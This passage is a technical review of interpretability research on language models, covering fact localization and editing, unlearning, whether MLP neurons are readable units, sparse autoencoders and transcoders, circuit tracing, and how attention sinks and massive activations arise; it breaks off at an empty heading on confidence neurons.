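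If many contributions add up to one fact, there may be no small set of neurons that stores it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which argues for explaining models neuron by neuron, tested this by switching neurons off. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model arrives at the answer.

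One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's activation is negative in these cases, so it adds the negative of its output vector, and "John" is visible only in the neuron's output. The neuron supplies a name common to both facts, so it isn't a store for either one.

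This result shows that information can be distributed across neurons and still be readable, although researchers have often treated "distributed" as if it meant "unreadable". The result is less encouraging for editing, because removing one fact may require changing many neurons, which would disturb other facts that share them. For example, switching off the "John" neuron might affect facts about both the Gospel of John and the password cracker John the Ripper.

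### Locating facts in order to edit or remove them

Researchers who edit models still use causal tracing, but usually more coarsely than Hase and colleagues did in their tests. They average the traces of many facts and choose one range of layers for the whole model. *Moir* (2026), for example, presents a method that traces 100 prompts and then edits the run of adjacent layers with the largest total effect. The paper cautions that the weights in those layers "do not store facts in isolation".

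An average trace could be a good guide to the best layers to edit overall, even if it doesn't help with individual facts. The evidence so far suggests that this depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing success in two models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across the layers of one model, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing effects had already declined. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a faulty trace probably doesn't explain the result for Dream. Editing Dream's later layers can apparently change an answer even though the model doesn't normally recall it there.

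In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which edits a version of Google's Gemma 3, layers chosen by tracing did slightly better than a simple default, the last three layers. They scored higher on four of five measures, by less than half a point on three and about 4 points on the fourth, but scored 2.4 points lower on the fifth. The last three layers are an easy default to beat, given that the last layer was the one place where ROME did worse in GPT-J. A fairer comparison would have included a fixed range of early-to-middle layers.

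*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) accepts the case against tracing and cites follow-up work that supports that case in more models. It proposes choosing which layers to edit by their gradients for the old and the new answer. A gradient measures how much a small change in the weights would affect an output, which is closer to what someone editing the model needs to know.

Some evidence that localization helps comes mostly from unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget something. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that studies of unlearning and editing often report much better results from targeted components than from random ones, although targeting gave no such advantage in the paper's own more general experiments. The paper attributes this lack of advantage to further training, which can move a computation to other components and make an earlier map outdated.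 Circuits made mostly of attention heads moved more readily than those made mostly of MLPs. The paper therefore expects localization to help more with removing facts, such as hazardous biology knowledge, than with removing a skill, such as continuing a repeated sequence, and its comparison of these two tasks supports this. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result, because targeting MLPs may work better than targeting random components even when tracing can't identify which MLP layer to choose for a given fact.

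All these studies lack an independent record of where a model keeps a fact, so checking one localization method against another shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location in advance. They continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. The task was then to make the models forget the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

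The unlearning methods that Boglioni and colleagues tested did well when judged only by the models' answers. But the methods were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. Shone and Dunlap (2026) likewise conclude, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that most of the methods they tested appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient-based method the correct weights, it erased the details well and resisted the attacks.

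This does not necessarily contradict the failure of tracing to help with Fact Erasure, because the two experiments measured different things. Hase and colleagues counted an erasure as successful if the right answer became less likely, which an edit at any of many locations can achieve. Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the information could be recovered. Location may matter much more for this, since overriding a fact from another layer would leave the original weights unchanged.

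However, these models were trained to confine a group of facts to 5% of their weights. Ordinary training doesn't do this, so an ordinary model may have no such small set to find. The experiment also doesn't support the idea that facts belong in MLP layers, because the models learned many of the details even though the chosen weights were scattered at random through the attention and MLP layers of all but the last two blocks.

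## MLP neurons as the units of explanation

The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel writer is much easier to describe by what it adds than by the texts that activate it. For several years most researchers described neurons by the texts that activate them, found the results confusing, and turned to features that a second network learned from the model. In 2026 several groups studied neurons again and reported that most neurons make sense.

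### Why researchers left neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Superposition is one possible cause, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes others. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, one as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but this is not superposition, because the concepts are at right angles and the layer has as many neurons as concepts.

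Attempts in 2023 to describe neurons automatically did badly. In an OpenAI project, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Shone and Dunlap add that a neuron's description could change with the collection of texts used to produce it. They also note that representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, as the previous section described.

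### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $x$, a basic version computes

$$f=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b.$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. Training brings $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. The dictionary usually has many more features than $x$ has entries, so it can assign separate features to concepts that overlap in the model.

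Suppose a model represents three concepts with two numbers, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). All three concepts change the first number, so it has no single meaning. An SAE with one feature for each direction, and offsets of zero, takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction. When only the second concept is present, the results are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so only the second concept's feature is active.

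When the first two concepts are present together, $x$ is (0.5, 0.87). The comparisons now give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the SAE identifies the right concepts but reconstructs them at half strength. Real SAEs also leave a remainder, called the error term, which nobody has interpreted. Researchers can add it back to make the model run normally, but part of the computation then passes through this unexplained term.

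A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer. An SAE describes the activations at one place, while a transcoder also describes how an MLP turns its input into its output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

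Even good replacements for neurons leave some of a model's activity unexplained. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports that these transcoders explain about 70–80% of the variance in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Training one with 65,536 features per layer for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs. A broad concept may also split into many narrow learned features, or a general feature may fail to respond when a more specific one covers the case.

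Even with a good dictionary of features, a model's weights are hard to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, replaces the MLP of a one-layer transformer with a transcoder and calculates the direct connection between every pair of tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to any output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Features share the residual stream, so a connection can be strong merely because two directions overlap. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.01 nats. But the connections that improved predictions still outnumbered the original model's 2.9 million parameters. The note still treats features as better units than neurons, on the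 grounds that neurons tend to be polysemantic.

### The case that neurons are already readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% result and, in 2019, had helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition. In that circuit, InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

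The essay argues that the last layer of InceptionV1 is hard to interpret because of the network's architecture. When Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the design, without changing the model's size or training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in that layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Smaller versions of the network had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

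Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. For example, one neuron activates strongly on the *Titanic* and weakly on topics that include other voyages and steam engines.

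These estimates also depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is understandable, and Cammarata thinks this kind of growth explains most of the remaining polysemanticity. But someone who had only the label "do it yourself" would not predict a response to "iy". So an estimate that 90% of poles have a main job doesn't imply that a short label predicts 90% of what neurons do. Cammarata also warns against treating the 90% figure as precise.

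*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the following month, measured prediction more directly. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first switched off weak activations, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token in each layer and setting the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%, which would raise perplexity by about 6% for a model with a loss of 2 nats. If they had removed one neuron at a time, the effect could have been small because other weak neurons compensated. They removed all the weak activations together, so those neurons could not compensate for one another. The result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons,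 because a neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next.

Tigges and colleagues then traced what activates each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for "Tornado". This method can group texts that look different if the neuron does the same thing in all of them.

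AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles what a specialized neuron responds to. In a harder test, the second model estimated the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's real activations with these estimates and measured how much this repaired the damage caused by ablating the neuron. In the high-activation range, the estimates repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

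The 73% measures how well descriptions capture the effects of individual neurons when they are strongly active. It isn't a share of the whole model's behavior, and it doesn't show what would happen if estimates replaced thousands of neurons at once and errors from each layer carried into later ones. But the 73% figure is better evidence than a person's judgment that a description sounds right, because a vague description would score poorly.

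### What a neuron adds, and why its sign matters

Shone and Dunlap approached polysemanticity by interpreting each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, a method for translating directions in the residual stream into words. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly, so the average gives a single linear translation for each layer. Some positions contribute noisy values that distort the average, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey present a version that filters out many of them. Shone and Dunlap also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

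Their first finding is that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. This is compatible with neurons that respond to many unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does, or that add different concepts in different contexts.

Shone and Dunlap's second finding is that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If each layer encoded information differently, neurons in layers 10 and 20 could write the same vector with different meanings. The finding suggests that researchers can usually compare outputs from different layers directly, without training a dictionary to match up the layers.

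Both findings depend on reading a neuron's sign correctly. A gated neuron's activation is a product of two factors, so there are four combinations of signs.

| $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ | $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (gate open) | 3 | 5.3 | adds the output vector |
| 2 (gate open) | −3 | −5.3 | subtracts the output vector |
| −1 (gate closed) | 3 | −0.8 | subtracts a little of it |
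| −1 (gate closed) | −3 | 0.8 | adds a little of it |

Swish never falls below about −0.28, so the activation is usually weak when the gate is closed. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, and its positive activations all come from the last row of the table. Researchers often describe a neuron by collecting the texts with the highest positive activations, but for this neuron they would be describing its minor effects. Likewise, the J-lens finds "John" in $-w$, the negative of the output vector.

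Strongly negative inputs have less effect in older, ungated neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose input is strongly positive on verbs such as "whispered" and "announced" and strongly negative on "is" and "are". Its nonlinear function, GELU, maps strongly negative inputs to almost zero, so the neuron produces an output for "whispered" and almost none for "is". A gated neuron with the same inputs could write opposite vectors for the two groups of verbs.

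Mildly negative inputs can still matter, since GELU and Swish turn them into small negative outputs. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, setting only the negative inputs of a small set of neurons to zero sharply reduced performance on grammar tests. Doing the same to many more neurons outside this set, so that perplexity rose equally, left grammar performance largely intact but did more harm on other tests. Treating negative values as noise would have hidden this difference.

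### A smaller share of a larger number

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement in reverse on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and calculated how many neurons each model has to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The share also fell and the number rose with size in the other three families of dense models (those without experts).

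| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons can fall while their number rises. The falling share supports the idea that larger models divide their work more finely, so that each neuron matters on fewer tokens. But because the number rises, a full account of one prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a clear description. "Already clean" might be a fair description of the individual neurons, but there would still be 286,000 of them to put together.

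The 92.2% figure also covers only neurons in the experts the router chose. Tigges and colleagues did not touch the model's shared expert, which processes every token. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai found that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, which is still sparse.

Another objection is that neurons in an expert may look selective only because the router sends that expert mostly similar tokens. To test this in two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's assignments with groups made by k-means, a standard method for sorting similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity seems to come from sorting the tokens first. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert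 depends much less on which token it is. inneratom-ai had not yet run the test on that model.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that descriptions should be tested on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, because interpretability is supposed to help predict behavior in unfamiliar situations. This is reasonable because average loss on ordinary text can rise only slightly even when there is serious damage on rare inputs, and a description is most likely to omit a neuron's rarest mode.

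Evidence against neurons as the units of explanation also comes from AlexNet, an older image model. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's most important neurons with the most important principal components of its activations. The components accounted for more of the network's function, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 suggests that a network's design can greatly affect how readable its neurons are, so the AlexNet result may not carry over to current language models. Results from the improved InceptionV1 don't settle whether neurons are good units of explanation in language models either.

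### Tracing circuits through neurons

A list of well-described neurons doesn't explain a behavior. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". They measured the difference between the two verbs' logits and assigned each neuron a share of it.

Ablating every neuron separately would take too long, so they used gradients, which estimate how much the logit difference would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly. A neuron's score is

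$$\text{score}(v)=\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are its activations on the plural and singular prompts and $m$ is the logit difference. The method, called RelP, calculates the gradient as if several parts of the network were linear. It keeps each attention pattern as it was on the original prompt. It also fixes the number by which normalization divides the residual stream, and the part of the Swish function that determines how far the gate is open.

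Gated neurons still multiply two signals, which makes it hard to divide credit between them. In the toy network from the first section, $g=2$ and $u=5$ gave an output of 10. Multiplying each signal by its gradient gives 2 × 5 = 10 for $g$ and 5 × 2 = 10 for $u$, a total of 20, twice the output. RelP halves the gradient, so each signal gets 5 and the scores add up to 10. This convention is sensible, but it doesn't remove the interaction between the signals.

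The circuit reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron separately at each token position. Circuits of similar size built from SAE features did no better. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by comparing features with the entries of an MLP's output vector. Using the activations of the hidden neurons instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

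Freezing parts of the model affected only which neurons were chosen. Arora and colleagues calculated the final scores on the original model, replacing the activations of all MLP neurons outside the chosen 200 with averages. The attention heads kept running, so the result describes the 200 neurons together with every attention head. In the name circuit work, the MLP layers kept running instead.

In the verb test, 200 neurons can be enough because the test measures only what makes the difference between "is" and "are" in simple sentences. Anything the two prompts share can stay at its average. Predicting ordinary text requires all the rest as well, which is why a Gemma model needs up to 286,000 neurons. Even for verbs, an explanation takes more connections than neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

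They then traced a two-step question, the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the more general "state" group didn't alter the top answer. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

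These interventions are good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step in producing "Austin". They reproduce a result that Anthropic researchers obtained in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders in a different model. But the six-part diagram contains fewer than a tenth of the traced neurons, chosen partly because people could understand them. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the full circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

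### What fixed attention leaves out

The 2025 work presented its results as attribution graphs. Each graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active transcoder features, the error terms and the output logits. The edges show how much each node contributes to later ones. Researchers calculate these contributions while holding the attention patterns and normalization fixed.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) shows that, for a given input, the values that attention heads move and the active transcoder features form a strictly linear graph. For a completed run, one can therefore trace every contribution exactly from the prompt to the answer. Using the graph to predict the effect of an intervention is harder because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, attention patterns, gates and normalization may all change afterward.

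The name task shows how much this can leave out. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a name mover head attends to "Mary" and copies it. Suppose it puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary" and 0.1 on the first "John", and copying a name with a weight of 1 would add 5 to its logit. The head then adds 3 to the logit for "Mary" and 0.5 to the one for "John". If the second "John" is replaced with "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". If the two weights also swap, the head adds 3 to the logit for "John" and 0.5 to the one for "Mary".

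| Who gives the drink | Weight on first "Mary" | Weight on first "John" | Lead for "Mary" in the real head | Lead for "Mary" with attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mary | 0.1 | 0.6 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

A graph of the first prompt would correctly show that the head carried "Mary" to the last position. But it would leave out the effect of the second "John", which determines which name the head copies. It would also leave out most of the role of the S-inhibition heads, which pass on this information by changing where the name movers attend. A graph of the second prompt would also be correct by itself. Comparing the two graphs would show that the attention weights had changed, but not why.

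In general, if a head puts a weight $A_j$ on position $j$ and moves the vector $u_j$ from there, a change in the prompt alters that position's contribution by

$$\Delta(A_j u_j)=A_j\,\Delta u_j+\Delta A_j\,u_j+\Delta A_j\,\Delta u_j.$$

Holding attention fixed keeps the first term and drops the other two. In the name example, the first term is close to zero because the vectors for the first "Mary" and "John" come before the word that changed, and nearly everything of interest is in the second term.

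The usual scores for attribution graphs do not measure this loss. *CLT-Forge* reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through features instead of error terms. Completeness here is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by importance, that comes from tokens and features instead of errors. It is a different measure from the completeness score in the first section. Both *CLT-Forge* scores count only what flows through the fixed attention patterns, so a graph of the name task could score 0.95 without explaining why the model chose Mary.

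*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, states that its graphs explain where information flows through attention but not why the model attends where it does, and that earlier work on language models had the same limitation. Neuron circuits traced with RelP have this limitation too, because a neuron that affects the answer only by changing where an attention head attends would get a score of zero. Replacing features with neurons removes the error terms but not this limitation.

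### Explaining attention through features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added explanations of attention patterns to attribution graphs. Their approach works because a head's score for two positions, before the softmax, multiplies a vector from one by a vector from the other. If we write the two vectors as sums of features, with strengths $f_a$ and $f_b$ and directions $d_a$ and $d_b$, the main part of the score becomes

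$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_a\sum_b f_a f_b\; d_a W_Q W_K^{\top} d_b^{\top}.$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at the attending position and one at the position that might receive attention. In the name task, one would hope to find a feature at "to" that marks the position of the repeated name and a feature at the first "John" that records the same position, with a negative term for the pair.

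The number of feature pairs grows quickly. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) replaced every part of GPT-2 with transcoders, including separate ones for the query and key vectors from which the heads compute their attention patterns. About 10 to 20 features were active at each token, so a single head's score for one pair of positions is a sum of roughly 100 to 400 products. GPT-2 small has 144 heads.

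Explaining a score also doesn't fully explain an attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores for all positions. If "Mary" and "John" both have a score of 2 and no other position matters, each gets half the weight. If the score for "John" drops to 0, the weight on "Mary" rises to 88%, although nothing about the pair "to" and "Mary" has changed. An account of why the head attends to "Mary" therefore has to include the features that lowered the score for "John".

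One response is to look for simpler structure in how a head compares queries and keys. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space used for this comparison into a few interpretable parts. The head gives a high score when features of the two positions line up in one of them. In large language models, the method found parts for categories of meaning and for binding, which links things that belong together. Another response is to analyze heads together. A 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, in which each feature has its own attention pattern, mixed from those of several heads. This would suit behaviors like the attention to previous tokens that Bushnaq and colleagues found spread across a layer.

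Researchers can also change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most attention weights became zero, then used cross-layer transcoders to trace which heads connect one feature with another. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the connection, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. On average, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to reach 90%. The resulting graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, so someone who wants to know why the original GPT-2 attended to a word would still have to check that both models do so for the same reasons.

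## Attention sinks and confidence neurons, which depend on several parts

In many language models, a large share of attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Some neurons in the last MLP layer have unusually large output vectors that barely favor one next token over another. Both facts are hard to explain by studying only the component in which each appears. Circuit-tracing methods that hold attention patterns and normalization fixed don't explain them either.

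### Why a head attends to a token it doesn't need

A head's attention weights come out of a softmax, so they always sum to 1, and the head always has to attend to something. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a head responds to apostrophes, and a text of 100 tokens contains none. If every position scores 0, each gets a weight of 0.01, and the head adds an average of 100 irrelevant vectors to the residual stream.

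The head can avoid this by attending to one position by default. If the first token scores 10 and the others still score 0, the first token's weight is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+99)$, or about 0.996. If the head also transforms that token's vector into something close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. The first token is then an attention sink. When an apostrophe does appear, it can still get most of the weight by scoring well above 10.

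Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a model with softmax attention needs a sink for one simple task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a single-layer model put substantial weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, its value matrices would have to turn those tokens' vectors into almost nothing. The model would then fail at the trigger, where the same matrices have to pass on the tokens' content. The weight therefore has to go to the first token, which has no content in this task. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at some position. A model that uses ReLU attention instead of softmax, so that the weights needn't sum to 1, can solve the task with no weight on the first token.

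Real heads behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and a head in Llama 2 7B that shows varied attention patterns on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia-like text. Someone who tested the Llama head only on Wikipedia-like text would conclude that it does nothing.

### How early layers create the sink

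A head can reliably favor the first token only if something distinguishes that token from the others. In most of the models examined so far, the first token is distinguished by a massive activation, in which a few entries of the residual stream at that position reach hundreds or thousands, far above the usual range. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise in the Llama and Qwen families.

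The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1, and an attention layer applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This moves its vector toward a direction that strongly activates an early MLP layer. Gated neurons multiply two readings of the residual stream, so doubling a large input can roughly quadruple the output. The MLP layer writes huge values, which stay in the residual stream because the middle layers add comparatively little to those entries. Near the end of the network, one or a few layers write opposite values that cancel them. This happens with almost any first token. In Llama 3 8B, 99.77% of the vocabulary produces these massive activations in the first position.

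Normalization then makes the vectors of different first tokens nearly identical. Suppose two of them have the vectors (1000, 500, 3, −2) and (1000, 500, −4, 1). RMSNorm turns these into about (1.79, 0.89, 0.005, −0.004) and (1.79, 0.89, −0.007, 0.002). The entries that distinguished the two tokens are now close to zero, so a head receives almost the same vector at the start of every text. Training can adjust the head's query and key matrices to give this vector a high score.

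Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the cause of massive activations to a single entry of the MLP layer's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, the second MLP layer writes the massive activations, and entry 894 of its input averages about 8.8 at the first token. In the example they plot, every other entry at that token is below 2. Entry 894 acts mainly through one neuron, whose output vector already has the shape of the massive activation. Massive activations appeared when they fed the layer random vectors with the largest value moved to entry 894, but not when they moved it to either of two other entries. They found a corresponding entry in five other models, where it acts through two or three neurons.

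Researchers still disagree about how the MLP layer amplifies its input. Sun and colleagues assume that the Swish function lets the relevant signals through almost unchanged, but Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of their six models, Llama 2 7B. That is also the model Sun and colleagues analyzed in most detail. The normalization just before the MLP may also contribute. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the normalization's learned scaling already enlarges the first token's vector much more than those of other tokens.

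### Removing the massive activations

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) deleted only what the first MLP layer of Llama 3 8B adds at the first token. They count a head as having a sink if the first token receives at least 30% of its attention on average. The share of heads with a sink normally reaches 85–100%, but it fell to zero after the deletion.

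Mao and colleagues made a smaller change, overwriting only entry 894 at the first token. In the next layer, the first token normally received 89% of all attention. When they set the entry to −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and its share fell to about 46%. Part of that remaining share arises because early positions have few tokens to attend to. In a ten-token sentence, even uniform attention would give the first token 29%. Any value above −2.5, including zero, left the share near 89%. A researcher who tested this entry in the usual way, by setting it to zero, would have concluded that it has nothing to do with the sink.

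These experiments show that finished models rely on massive activations to form sinks. To find out whether sinks can form without them, Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one aspect of the design or training at a time. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
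| MLP layers replaced with more attention layers | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Normalization replaced with DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Trained to predict only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

DynamicTanh limits each entry of a vector separately instead of dividing the whole vector by its size. The model that used it had more sinks than the standard model but almost no massive activations. The model in the last row had activations ten times as large as the standard model's and far fewer sinks. So neither phenomenon requires the other. MLP layers aren't necessary for either one, since the model without them gradually built up smaller massive activations and formed sinks in most of its heads. As in the experiments that froze part of a transformer, training produced a similar result in another way.

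In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalization from already trained GPT-2 models. They replaced the varying divisor with a fixed average, one normalization step at a time, and kept fine-tuning so the model could adapt. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token shrank to roughly the size of the others, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. In the original GPT-2 Medium, most of the growth in that vector comes from attention in layer 3, not from an MLP layer. An account of sinks that starts with an early MLP layer therefore fits the Llama and Qwen families better than GPT-2.

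### What sinks are for

If a sink lets a head do nothing, a model with a more direct way to switch heads off shouldn't need one. The gated model in the table supports this, since its gates can shut off a head depending on the current input and sinks nearly disappeared. When Sun and colleagues used gates that were learned in training but stayed the same for every input, 41.3% of heads still had sinks. The ability to switch a head off for some inputs and not for others seems to be what matters.

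The model in the last row of the table also used softmax, so its attention weights had to sum to 1, yet it formed few sinks. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. A head that deals with nearby words can use the first token to avoid drawing on distant ones, which is less useful in a model that never has to predict from a short context. The softmax constraint explains why a head that has to stay idle needs a sink, but the training data apparently influence how often heads have to stay idle.

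Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues emphasize the whole network more. Each attention layer mixes information from different tokens, and too much mixing would make the tokens' vectors alike. In their account, roughly the first fifth of the layers mix information widely, the middle layers use sinks to stop most of the mixing, and the last 15% or so refine the prediction. This account is largely compatible with the other explanations, since an idle head mixes nothing.

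A model that depends on sinks may still have stronger ones than it needs. Shi and colleagues weakened sinks, without removing them, by masking some of the entries that the attention layers read. A fine-tuned Qwen3-4B then made small gains of between 0.09 and 0.85 points on five tests.

An analyst who looked only at attention patterns would probably conclude that the first token is the most important in the text, even though almost any token could have been in that position. A better-informed analyst might recognize the sink and label the head inactive, which would be right for that text but perhaps wrong for another. Because the pattern appears in the middle layers, neither analyst would have a reason to look for its cause in an MLP layer near the start of the network.

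### Neurons that change only confidence

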